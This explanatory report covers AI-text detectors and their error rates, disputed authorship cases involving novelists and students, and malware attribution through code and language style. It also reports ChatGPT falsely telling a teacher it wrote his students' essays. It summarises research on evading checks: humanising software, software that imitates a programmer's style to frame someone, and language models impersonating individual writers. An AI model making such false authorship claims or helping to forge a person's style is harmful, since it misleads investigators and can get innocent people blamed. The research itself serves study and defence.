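A chatbot does none of these calculations when a teacher pastes in an essay and asks whether the chatbot wrote it. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT this about his students' essays. It answered yes for many of them, and he held up the grades of a class that was about to graduate.

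### How often detectors are wrong

The first detectors were poor. OpenAI's own, released in January 2023, caught 26% of machine-written texts and flagged 9% of human ones, and the company withdrew it that July. The best-known finding of bias comes from *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The detectors flagged 61% of these essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. They made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only about 12% on average.

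That result is out of date because those detectors relied on perplexity, and newer ones mostly do not. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test taken in many countries. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin reported false positive rates of 1.4% for learners of English and 1.3% for native speakers on texts of at least 300 words, with a wider gap on shorter texts. However, Turnitin was reporting on its own product, and the GRE detectors had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of essay they judged.

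Pratama (2025), in *The Accuracy-Bias Trade-Offs in AI Text Detection Tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on abstracts of scholarly articles and found that errors still fell disproportionately on non-native speakers and on certain disciplines. Bias depends on the detector, so it is an overstatement for a student to say that detectors in general are biased against non-native speakers, or for a university to say that this was disproved. The university should have figures for the detector it uses.

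The strongest independent evidence for detectors comes from a 2025 study by Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* tests three commercial products, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and one free detector on about 2,000 human passages, including product reviews, news, novels and CVs, and on machine versions of them. The commercial products clearly outperformed the free one. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that had been through a "humaniser", software meant to disguise machine writing. Only Pangram could hold false positives to 0.5% without missing much more machine text.

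Smaller tests of other products are less reassuring. Dik and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on 28 machine-written and 50 human essays of 40 to 800 words. It flagged nearly all the machine-written essays, but also a handful of the human ones. Fifty human essays are too few to give a reliable false-positive rate, but they are enough to show that false positives are not hard to find.

These figures don't apply equally to texts of every length and genre. Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words in 2023 because short texts produced more errors, and it does not score poetry, scripts, lists or code. An accuser who runs one suspicious paragraph through a detector is using it outside the vendor's conditions.

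*Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested a dozen detectors on human writing that language models had edited to different degrees. The detectors often classed lightly polished text as machine-written. If a student wrote an essay and accepted a chatbot's corrections, a detector may correctly identify a machine's effect on the wording, but the accusation that the student did not write the essay is false. Whether accepting the corrections breaks the rules can depend on the university.

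### The case for using detectors

Without software, teachers rely on their own suspicions, which are less reliable. Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Do Teachers Spot AI?*, found that neither trainee nor experienced teachers could reliably tell ChatGPT's essays from students' work, and that both groups were overconfident. People who use chatbots heavily for writing can do much better. When Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took a majority vote of five such people, it misjudged only one of 300 articles, but few misconduct panels have members with that experience. A university that bans detectors may therefore end up relying on judgments whose error rate nobody has measured. Missed cheating also harms honest students if the cheaters get better marks.

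The number of false flags also depends on how many papers are checked. Turnitin said in 2024 that its detector had reviewed more than 200 million papers in its first year. The table shows the effect of different false positive rates if everyone were honest and errors occurred at random.

| False positive rate | Honest students flagged at least once in 40 essays | False flags in 200 million essays |
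|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 200,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 20,000 |

Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation when it switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. These errors probably aren't random. If a detector reacts to something in a person's style, fewer students will be accused than the table suggests, but the same students will be accused repeatedly, and a second flag will look like confirmation of the first.

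The bottom row shows the rate that Pangram claims, which a test of a few thousand texts is too small to establish. If a detector makes no mistakes on 2,000 human passages, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.15% with 95% confidence, fifteen times the claimed rate. The evidence does put Pangram far ahead of the detectors of 2023, but it doesn't settle whether Pangram is wrong once in a thousand times or once in ten thousand on a particular kind of writing. That difference matters a great deal to somebody whose novel Pangram has flagged.

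### Thélyson Orélien

Orélien, a Haitian-born Canadian, was the success of France's autumn publishing season in 2026. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), follows a Haitian refugee's journey to Canada. It had won the Fnac novel prize and was in the running for the Goncourt, France's leading literary award, when an anonymous X account with 92 followers posted screenshots from the AI-text detector Pangram on 21 September and said that AI had written almost all of the book.

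Other detectors gave conflicting results when newsrooms across the political spectrum ran the novel through them, according to de Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*. Two days after the post, 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that both of Orélien's publishers still supported him. The Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its list on 25 September, according to Murua (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*.

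Disagreement between detectors is weaker support for Orélien than it seems, because a poor detector misses a lot of machine text and its verdict of "human" does not clear an author. The Academy's own check was more useful. It ran the other fifteen novels on the list through Pangram, and its president said that they passed, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs". That suggests Pangram does not routinely flag French literary fiction. But fifteen novels without a serious flag are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 18%, and those novels may not resemble Orélien's in style. A hundred flagged passages from one novel also do not count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence, since one quirk of the author's prose could trigger them all.

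The newspaper *Le Figaro* identified the man behind the account as Samuel Fitoussi, one of its own columnists and a critic of "woke" fiction, who said that he had not worked alone. De Vignemont argues that the group wanted to bring down a Black immigrant author whom the literary establishment was about to honour. A political motive can't change Pangram's output for a given text, but it can affect whose books get scanned. A group that scans many novels and publishes only the worst result has many chances to find a false positive.

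The investigation then turned from the novel's style to its files. According to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026), Orélien and his Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, began assembling a detailed record to show that he had written the book. A few weeks later, Boréal said that Orélien had decided to stop. It commissioned an outside analysis of the manuscript's successive versions, which found "AI markers" in the metadata, the hidden information that software stores with a document. On 21 October, Boréal announced that it would not reprint the novel or publish him again. It said it did not know how much AI had contributed and probably never would.

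Orélien denies that a machine generated any sentence of the novel and says he used AI only for research. He also says he began the book in 2017 and finished a first draft in 2019. The 2019 date is unusually easy to test because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. A file that reliably dates from 2019 and contains recognisably the same prose would refute the accusation for every page it covers. The markers show that an AI tool handled some version of the file, but not whether it wrote chapters, checked spelling or supplied a pasted research note.

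The accused author has admitted plagiarism in some early work, after journalists found paragraphs nearly identical to other writers' texts. Readers could compare the paragraphs themselves, and he apologised. The plagiarism damages his credibility, but copying from a book years ago is not evidence that a chatbot wrote the disputed text.

The German publisher Rowohlt waited longer, cancelling its planned spring 2027 translation on 13 November. idowa's *Rowohlt streicht Übersetzung von Orélien-Buch* (2026) quotes the publisher as objecting to undisclosed use of generative AI, a narrower charge than the one made in September. The headline to Knipphals's *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* (2026) omits this distinction and calls the book an AI-written novel.

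### Jerry Falade

Falade's case hardly involved a score. He is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, and his first crime novel was *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. After an auction with fourteen bidders, Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, agreed to a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million. His agent, Marc Gerald of Europa Content, withdrew the manuscript on 29 July 2026, as allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) also reports.

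According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), Gerald explained that the agency had questioned Falade about AI while offering the book to publishers and could no longer substantiate what he had told it. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade says that the story, characters, humour and voice are his, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages to prove it.

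SmarterArticles treats the book as condemned because its authorship couldn't be proved, since nobody had found that a machine wrote it. That is partly right, but an agent has to vouch for a book to buyers, so a change in the author's account is a real reason to worry. Outsiders can't assess that reason without knowing what changed. An author who first says "no AI" could later mention a grammar checker or admit that a chatbot drafted scenes, and either would be a change in his account. As of mid-November, Falade had lost the deal and maintained his denial, and no tribunal had examined his drafts.

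### Three disputes in education

In early 2026 a New York judge ruled for Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University. Turnitin's detector had flagged a history essay he wrote in his first year, and the university had concluded that he used AI. He denied it and pointed to other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. Justice Randy Sue Marber called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record.

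A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks whether the decision had a rational basis and followed the university's own rules, so the court did not have to decide who wrote the essay. That test is separate from the standard of proof a university panel applies. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Turnitin was wrong about Newby, though it left the university with no finding against him. His family reportedly spent more than $100,000 to obtain the ruling, which is more than most students could afford.

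A school in Hingham, Massachusetts, fared better in court because it had evidence beyond a detection score. After Turnitin flagged a script that a boy and his partner had submitted for a history project, the teacher checked the document's revision history. It showed that the boy had spent about 52 minutes in the file, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and that he had pasted in large blocks of text. Some of the books cited did not exist, which anyone could check in a library catalogue. His parents sued, and in November 2024 a federal judge in Boston refused to order the school to change his grade while the case continued, finding that the school was likely to win.

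In October 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which would be some 1,500 cases on the ABC's count. This is not a false positive rate, because some of those students may have cheated without leaving enough evidence.

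One of the people the university cleared was Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. The university decided her case itself, which took six months. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

### Drafts, version history and the burden of proof

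Although the accuser in principle has to prove misconduct, a detector's score often leads to a request that the student or author prove their innocence. The ABC found that Australian Catholic University had asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. They could refuse, but a student who faces repeating a unit has a strong reason to comply.

The records vary in how much they prove. Notes, plot plans and messages to friends show where ideas came from, but a chatbot could still have written the sentences. A series of saved drafts is stronger evidence, though someone could ask a chatbot for successive revisions and save each one. Version history, which Google Docs and some other programs keep automatically, is stronger still because it shows false starts, deletions and moved sentences as the text grows. Microsoft Word files also contain hidden numbers that mark which text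 was added between one save and the next, so a page added all at once can stand out. None of these records rules out that someone retyped a chatbot's answer from another screen.

The absence of records can prove less than their presence, especially where many honest students don't have them. If 80% of honest students have a convincing version history and 30% of cheats manage to produce one, then honest students are about 2.7 times as likely as cheats to have one, and cheats are 3.5 times as likely as honest students to lack one. On a course where many people write offline, perhaps only 50% of honest students and 15% of cheats would have one. Cheats would then be only 1.7 times as likely to lack one. A panel that treats missing drafts as proof of guilt is assuming that nearly every honest writer keeps them.

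Even a full set of drafts and notes may not clear an author. In November 2026 the London agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested AI use. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), from a company that sells AI writing software, lists a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein among those reportedly being undone. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe acknowledged that Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans, but concluded that there was still "a significant question-mark over the novel". Schmidt also mentions that two other detectors had not flagged it.

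Mertens denies using AI, cites her drafts, handwritten notes and research, and is taking legal advice, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Eleven drafts should be strong evidence that she wrote the book if the early ones are rough and the later ones show a person's changes of mind, but very weak evidence if all eleven are polished. Reading them to find out takes days, while a scan for AI text takes minutes and buyers are waiting.

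The writers least able to produce drafts or a version history include those who draft by hand and throw the paper away, use a library computer, keep saving over the same file, or have lost access to an old university account. If someone drafts in their first language and then translates, the version history may show finished English appearing in large blocks, as pasted chatbot text would. Telling students at the start of a course which records to keep would help many of them, but it would not help the author of a book begun years earlier, who had no reason to expect to need them.

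## Can style identify who wrote malware, and can it be forged to blame someone else?

Malware is software that spies on, damages or locks other people's computers. Its authors don't hand over drafts or a version history, so investigators have to work from the program itself. Code stylometry treats the program as a text of unknown authorship and looks for its author's habits. Malware is harder to attribute than a student's essay because investigators often have only a machine-translated version of the code, several people may have worked on it, and whoever wrote it has good reason to make it look like someone else's.

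### What survives of a programmer's habits

Two programmers may write quite different code to add up a list of numbers. One calls the result "total", indents with tabs and does the whole job in one function, a named block of instructions. The other calls it "s", indents with two spaces and splits the job among three short functions. These habits are visible in source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

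Analysts represent a program's structure, apart from its names and spacing, as a syntax tree. The tree shows which instructions sit inside others, such as a test inside a loop inside a function. A programmer who tends to put loops inside loops produces a deep tree, whatever names they choose.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It discards comments, layout and often most names, but it has to preserve what the program does, so some of the structure survives. Analysts recover this structure with a disassembler, which lists the machine instructions, and a decompiler, which reconstructs rough source code from them. They can then map the program's control flow, the points where it branches or repeats a step.

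| Trace | Example | What removes or blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Tabs or spaces, blank lines | Formatting tools, compilers |
| Naming | "total" or "s" | Compilers, a team's naming rules |
| Syntax | Deep nesting, many short functions | Shared templates, a compiler's rewriting |
| Control flow | Where the program branches and repeats | A compiler's rewriting, tools that scramble code |

Layout is the easiest part of coding style to lose. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) reports that a program using layout alone identified 27.5% of programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had reformatted the code.

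Other people's code is a bigger problem than lost traces. Most software includes shared libraries, ready-made code that thousands of programs use. Malware authors also buy, copy and adapt one another's work. A programmer who accepts suggestions from an AI coding tool brings the tool's style into the program.

### The founding experiments

Modern code stylometry grew out of Google Code Jam, a programming contest in which thousands of people solved the same problems. Because every entry to a problem did the same job, a program could only tell contestants apart by how they wrote their code. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, measured about 120,000 features of this code and found 928 useful, of which 44% came from syntax trees and 1% from layout. They trained a random forest, a large set of simple decision procedures that vote for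 a candidate, on eight files per person and tested it on a problem not used in training.

*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015; final version published 2018) extended the approach to compiled programs.

| Code | Candidates | Attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, everyone solving the same problems | 250 | 95% |
| Source code, assorted problems | 250 | 98% |
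| Source code, assorted problems | 1,600 | 94% |
| Compiled programs | 100 | 96% |
| Compiled programs | 600 | 83% |
| Compiled programs, heaviest optimisation | 100 | 89% |
| Compiled code from GitHub, a site for sharing code | 50 | 65% |

Compiler optimisation, which rewrites a program to make it faster or smaller, removed less of the style than one might expect. The researchers found that skilled programmers were easier to identify than weaker ones, which suggests that people develop a style as they gain experience. Assorted problems probably gave a higher score than identical ones because the identification program could partly rely on what the code was for. The GitHub test is the closest to ordinary software, since its files could contain borrowed code, and its score is the lowest in the table.

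In their study of compiled programs, Caliskan and colleagues assumed that the analyst knew which compiler and settings had been used. They did not test encrypted programs or programs written by several people, and malware is often both.

Every figure in the table also applies only when the author is on the list of candidates. Both studies tested a confidence threshold below which the method names nobody. In the 2015 test, a threshold of 15% of the votes correctly rejected all 420 files by thirty programmers who were not on the list, but one of those files received 14.7%, so a slightly different group might have produced false positives. With compiled programs, about one decision in ten was still wrong at the best threshold.

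The 2015 study also tested a case with a single suspect, and that result matters more to an accused programmer. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained the program on eight files by the suspect, whom they called Mallory, and one file by each of eight other people. They then tested it on new files by Mallory and by an outsider. The program correctly attributed all of Mallory's files, but it also attributed 18% of the outsider's files to Mallory.

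A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.18, or about 5.6. If twenty contractors are equally likely to have written a piece of sabotage, a match raises the probability that a given contractor wrote it from 5% to only 23%. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that code the program assigns to Mallory is very probably Mallory's, but this is true only if other evidence already points to Mallory.

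The test closest to a criminal investigation was a small one on a hacker forum, Nulled.IO. After somebody leaked the forum's private messages in 2016, Caliskan and colleagues found four members who had claimed a total of thirteen programs as their own. The method attributed three members' programs correctly and classified the fourth member's only program as the work of none of those three. The result is encouraging, but telling three people apart is much easier than finding one author among thousands.

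### Unfamiliar code and AI-written code

More recent tests show how much these results depend on contest code. Yemets and Horváth trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, and tested it on each author's solutions to tasks left out of that author's training data. Among the 1,000 most active contestants, it identified the right author 70.7% of the time. With only about ten solutions per person, accuracy fell to 27.9% among 636 contestants and 11.3% among another 1,000.

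On student coursework it was right 0.2% of the time among 690 students and 0.06% among 812, about the same as random guessing. The 2015 study also tested on unseen problems and did far better with nine solutions per person, so CodeBERT may account for some of the drop in accuracy. But a companion comparison of several kinds of model found the same gap between contests and coursework. In one Python course, though, the best model correctly identified 37% of 500 students, far above chance but still wrong for most of them.

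Yemets and Horváth cite work by Dauber and colleagues, who found that small, incomplete fragments of code are much harder to attribute, but that combining several fragments from the same account restores high accuracy. This helps with an account that has posted code repeatedly, but not with a single fragment left on a hacked computer.

General-purpose language models can also identify who wrote a piece of code without special training. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) gave them one code sample from each candidate and had them compare the candidates in tournament rounds. Mikros (2025), in the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, puts their accuracy at roughly two-thirds among hundreds of authors. An investigator can therefore get a name quickly and with little data, but it will be the wrong name about a third of the time, even when the true author is among the candidates.

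AI-written code has the stylistic habits of the model that produced it. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) assembled 32,000 C programs written by eight models. According to Mikros, the resulting classifier distinguished closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, more than 97% of the time. An investigator could use such a result to ask the company that runs the model for records, but it wouldn't show which of the model's millions of users asked for the code. AI-written code could also mislead investigators, because two strangers who rely on the same tool will probably write more alike than they used to, and a method trained on human code might mistake them for one person. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

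### A person, a group and a state

Most malware attribution names a group rather than a person. Security firms track advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are attackers with the skill and money to stay hidden in a network for months. A name such as APT28 or Lazarus Group is a label for a series of attacks that seem to share tools, servers and targets. Firms differ on which attacks belong under a label, and the label doesn't identify the people behind them.

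Naming a person requires evidence of who was at the keyboard, such as an account in their name, and naming a state requires evidence of who employed or directed the attackers. Similar code can help connect an attack with a group, but it is little help in identifying the person or the state because people sell, steal and leak code. Uncertainty also accumulates, so an investigator who is 90% sure that a group carried out an attack, and 90% sure that the group works for a particular government, can be only 81% sure of both.

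Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, tested a program that attributes malware to groups. It relied mainly on the text contained in each piece of malware, so it recognised a group's toolkit more than anyone's personal style. They trained it on samples from twelve groups, and 91% of its answers were right when every test sample came from one of the twelve. When they left one group at a time out of the training but kept its samples in the test, that figure fell to 78% on average, because the program had to assign the missing group's malware to one of the other eleven.

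The worst result came when they left out the Gorgon Group, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan. Precision fell to 54%, and the program assigned much of the group's malware to APT28 and APT29, both suspected to be Russian, so anyone who relied on the result would have blamed the wrong country.

Williams and colleagues then built a version that could leave a sample unattributed. It made a separate yes-or-no decision about each group and named one only if the evidence was strong. It rejected 88% of the missing groups' samples on average, but only 53% of the Gorgon Group's. In their hardest test, 87% of samples came from sixty groups outside the training data, and the program rejected 94% of those.

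Even this leaves many errors, because most of the samples come from unseen groups. Of 1,000 samples in that mixture, 870 would come from unseen groups, and the program would wrongly attribute about 52 of them to a known group. It would attribute about 91 of the other 130, about 86 of them correctly. So about 40% of its attributions would be wrong. The reported precision of 92% is much higher, apparently because it leaves out samples from unseen groups.

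The labels treated as correct answers are also open to question. For most of this malware, there is no confession or court finding, and the labels come from analysts' earlier attributions. A program trained on an analyst's mistake will repeat it, and the program and the analyst may then look like independent sources that agree.

### The Sony Pictures hack

In November 2014 attackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace erased data at Sony Pictures and published stolen emails and films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said the malware used against Sony resembled malware it had already attributed to North Korea in its code, encryption and deletion methods, and that internet addresses linked the Sony malware to North Korean infrastructure.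 It said it could not publish everything it knew without exposing its sources.

Many security specialists found this unconvincing, and a linguistic analysis published a few days later added to their doubts. The consultancy Taia Global and the linguist Shlomo Argamon searched the attackers' messages for traces of the writers' first language, which often appear when people translate familiar phrases word for word. They checked whether twenty phrases that sounded odd in English would be natural in Korean, Mandarin, Russian or German. According to the *New York Times*, fifteen fitted Russian, nine fitted Korean and none fitted Mandarin or German. Argamon's team concluded that the writers were probably Russian speakers.

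Twenty phrases are very little evidence, and nobody knew how accurate this test was on messages of this kind. Nine of the phrases fitted Korean, so the result favoured one language without ruling out the other. The analysis also assumed that the writers weren't pretending. Even if it was right, its conclusion applied only to whoever wrote the messages, and they may not have written the malware or chosen the target.

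In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the bureau's behavioural analysts had compared the style of the messages with that of messages from earlier attacks it attributed to North Korea, and had found that the same people were responsible. The FBI hasn't published that comparison, so outsiders can't judge it against Argamon's. Comey also said that the attackers had sometimes failed to disguise their connections and had used internet addresses that only North Koreans used.

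Much more evidence became public in September 2018, when the Justice Department released a 179-page criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Investigators had used about a hundred search warrants to examine roughly a thousand email and social media accounts. The complaint describes links between accounts in Park's own name, accounts under a false name, and accounts the attackers used to prepare the intrusion. Such evidence can connect an attack to a person, which neither the malware nor the messages could do. But outsiders can read only the FBI's description of most of the records, and no trial has tested them. North Korea denies involvement and says Park does not exist.

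### The WannaCry ransom notes

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment to release them, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Within days, Neel Mehta of Google pointed out that an early version shared code with a program that security firms attributed to the Lazarus Group, which they link to North Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, considered whether the code was a false flag, planted to make investigators blame someone else. It thought this unlikely, partly because the code was missing from the later version that caused the damage, and a forger would probably have left it in.

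The American security firm Flashpoint compared the ransom note's 28 language versions. Most, including the Korean one, closely matched what Google Translate produced from the English text. The Chinese notes, however, read like the work of a fluent speaker and contained material missing from the others. The English note was competent apart from one mistake that a native speaker would be unlikely to make. Flashpoint concluded with high confidence that the authors were fluent in Chinese, but cautioned that this did not establish their nationality.

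Some news reports treated Flashpoint's finding as evidence against a North Korean attack, but it is weak evidence because many North Koreans who work abroad speak Chinese. According to the 2018 complaint, which also covers WannaCry, Park had worked in the Chinese city of Dalian for a North Korean front company. If a fluent Chinese note is almost as probable from a North Korean team with members in China as from a Chinese gang, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the note hardly helps to choose between them. Flashpoint may well be right about the writer without contradicting the official account of who was responsible.

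The United States, Britain and several allies formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 but published little evidence at the time. The complaint against Park later described overlaps in code and internet addresses between WannaCry and other attacks, including the one on Sony. Anyone with the malware can check the code, but not the account records, which are stronger evidence for naming Park.

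### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the organisers' website, wireless network and ticketing. Security firms soon found similarities between it and the Lazarus Group's programs, the tools of Chinese groups, and malware that governments blamed on Russia. Analysts using similar methods on the same program could therefore argue for three different culprits.

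The strongest clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus seemed to be a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build. Few people ever look at this record, which describes the tools used, and the one in Olympic Destroyer was identical to the one in an earlier Lazarus program. In March 2018 Kaspersky's researchers compared the record with the rest of the malware and found that it described much older tools than those that had built the program. The attackers must have copied it from the Lazarus program to make investigators blame North Korea.

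The false clue was convincing because it looked like something an author leaves by accident. Analysts often trust small habits for the same reason, assuming nobody thinks to fake them. Kaspersky exposed this forgery because the clue contradicted other parts of the program. A more careful forger might have left no contradiction, and successful false flags can't be counted because they go undetected.

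The later attribution relied more on the attackers' other activity. According to Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019), Michael Matonis of the security firm FireEye started from an infected document sent to people connected with the Games. He linked it to similar documents aimed at Ukrainian targets, and then to an internet address that the FBI had connected with Russian intrusions into American election systems. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included this one. According to the indictment, two of them developed parts of Olympic Destroyer. Russia denies responsibility.

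The indictment contains prosecutors' allegations, and it doesn't explain how they know which officer wrote which component. The public evidence is good for the false flag, which several firms could examine themselves, and reasonably good for the link to a Russian group. Outsiders have to rely on the American government's word for the claims about the two individuals.

### Imitating a programmer

Besides planting a false record in a program, a forger can mislead investigators by imitating a particular programmer's style, which could put an innocent person under suspicion. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 programmers with no training in forgery to try this. The programmers studied code by two authors, then altered a file by one to look like the other's work. The researchers ran the 2015 attribution method on the altered files and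 also showed them to a separate group of 21 people acting as analysts.

A year later, *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* described software that imitates a programmer's style automatically. It makes small changes to a file, without changing what the file outputs, until an attribution program identifies the chosen target as the author. The researchers tested it on pairs drawn from twenty programmers, using two well-known attribution methods.

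| Who imitated the target | Who judged | How often the imitation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | Attribution program | 61% |
| People, after seeing the program's answers | Attribution program | 70% |
| People | Human analysts who did not expect forgeries | 57% |
| People | Human analysts warned of forgeries | 24% |
| Software, with samples of the target's code | Two attribution programs | 77% and 81% |
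| Software, without access to the judging program | Attribution program | 52% |

The 52% figure is probably the most relevant to a real case, because a forger will seldom be able to consult the program that investigators use. Even without that access, about half the attempts worked. Fifteen people asked to pick out the altered files were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that both methods could be "abused to trigger false allegations".

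The stronger of the two methods identified the right author about 90% of the time when nobody interfered, but the software could make it name an innocent target 77% of the time. If the only question is whether a programmer wrote the code or was framed, a match has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.90/0.77, or about 1.2, and barely helps to answer that. The match could still be strong evidence against a coincidental resemblance. Investigators therefore need to ask whether anybody had a motive to frame the suspect and access to the suspect's code, which anyone has if the suspect publishes it on GitHub.

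Simko and colleagues found that warning the analysts that some files were forgeries helped, but it also lowered their accuracy on genuine code from 92.7% to 76.2%, because every small inconsistency now looked suspicious. When the analysts compared a forgery side by side with a genuine file, they did no better than chance at telling which was which. So a guilty programmer may benefit from claiming to be the victim of a forgery, since analysts who take the claim seriously will start to doubt authentic code.

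The experiments' limits affect the rates in both directions. All the code was short and came from contests, and Simko and colleagues had tidied its layout beforehand. The attribution methods were not designed to withstand forgery. But the forgers in the first study were volunteers with a short session and no stake in the result, while a determined attacker could spend weeks.

### Imitating a person's prose

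Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recall several British murders in which the killer sent messages as the victim. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a trip around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but linguists who compared the emails found that he used them in a different grammatical way than she did.

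That case supports the idea that an imitator copies the obvious features of someone's writing but misses habits that nobody notices. It can't show how often imitation works, because a killer whose messages raised no suspicion wouldn't be among the known cases. The messages also deceived relatives for a time, and an employer may never ask a linguist to examine a suspect message.

Experiments with amateur writers give a mixed answer. Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt had twelve people write essays in their normal style, then one essay that hid their style and one that imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Researchers later tried more than a thousand methods on the disguised essays, and none identified the writers significantly better than chance. *Detecting Stylistic Deception* (Juola, 2012) tested an easier question, whether a writer was disguising their style at all. Juola's program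 detected five of six deceptive essays, including all three McCarthy imitations, so imitation seems to leave its own traces.

But the program also flagged six of 28 honest essays, and more than half of its flags were wrong. Juola suggests that an analyst in court could answer a claim of forgery by saying that the text lacks the marks of imitation. That answer deserves little confidence, because the test had only three writers and the program missed one deceptive essay in six.

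Language models could help anyone imitate another person's writing, but imitations by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did not pass as the real person's work in tests by Zeng and Nini. They had the model rewrite a text in the style of particular people, using samples of their emails, text messages or tweets. They tried four kinds of request, from a single sentence to detailed guidance, and tested the results with six authorship verification methods. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people, partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary.

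This result reassures people who fear being framed, but a method that rejects a text because it has a chatbot's vocabulary might also reject a message that the suspect wrote and a chatbot polished. An investigator could then wrongly clear the real author.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had newer models, including Claude Opus, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each imitate 100 ordinary Amazon reviewers after seeing samples of their reviews. They measured the distance between texts with the embedding program LUAR. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart and reviews by different people 0.37, so they counted an imitation as successful if it came within about 0.26 of the real author.

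Most of the models did poorly, and their imitations resembled one another more than they resembled the people they were meant to copy. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by reusing whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people reuse their own. An investigator who relied only on the LUAR score could accuse the wrong person, though one who had the samples could find the reused text with an ordinary text comparison.

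People who wrote consistently were easier to copy, but a distinctive style made no reliable difference. The researchers had deliberately picked reviewers with consistent styles, so the models would probably do worse with typical people. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to reproduce everyday writers from a few samples. Gupta and Ishihara report that models did worst on blogs and forums and better on news and on email, which is what an office forger would need to imitate.

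More elaborate attacks succeed more often. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which verification systems accepted an imitation up to 78% of the time when open-source models were used more strategically than in a simple request. That figure comes from the most favourable conditions, but it is close to the rates for code. The two sets of findings seem to differ mainly because of the effort involved, since a single request to a chatbot usually fails but an attacker who can plan around the verification method often succeeds.

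The models also keep changing. Mikros describes GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors as clearly separable from the real works, but also cites Japanese research in which a newer model's writing was closer to human writing. None of these tests included the models released in autumn 2026. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 can name some authors from a single text, so it has evidently learned something about how particular people write. A separate experiment is needed to show whether it can also reproduce their style well enough to pass a verification test.

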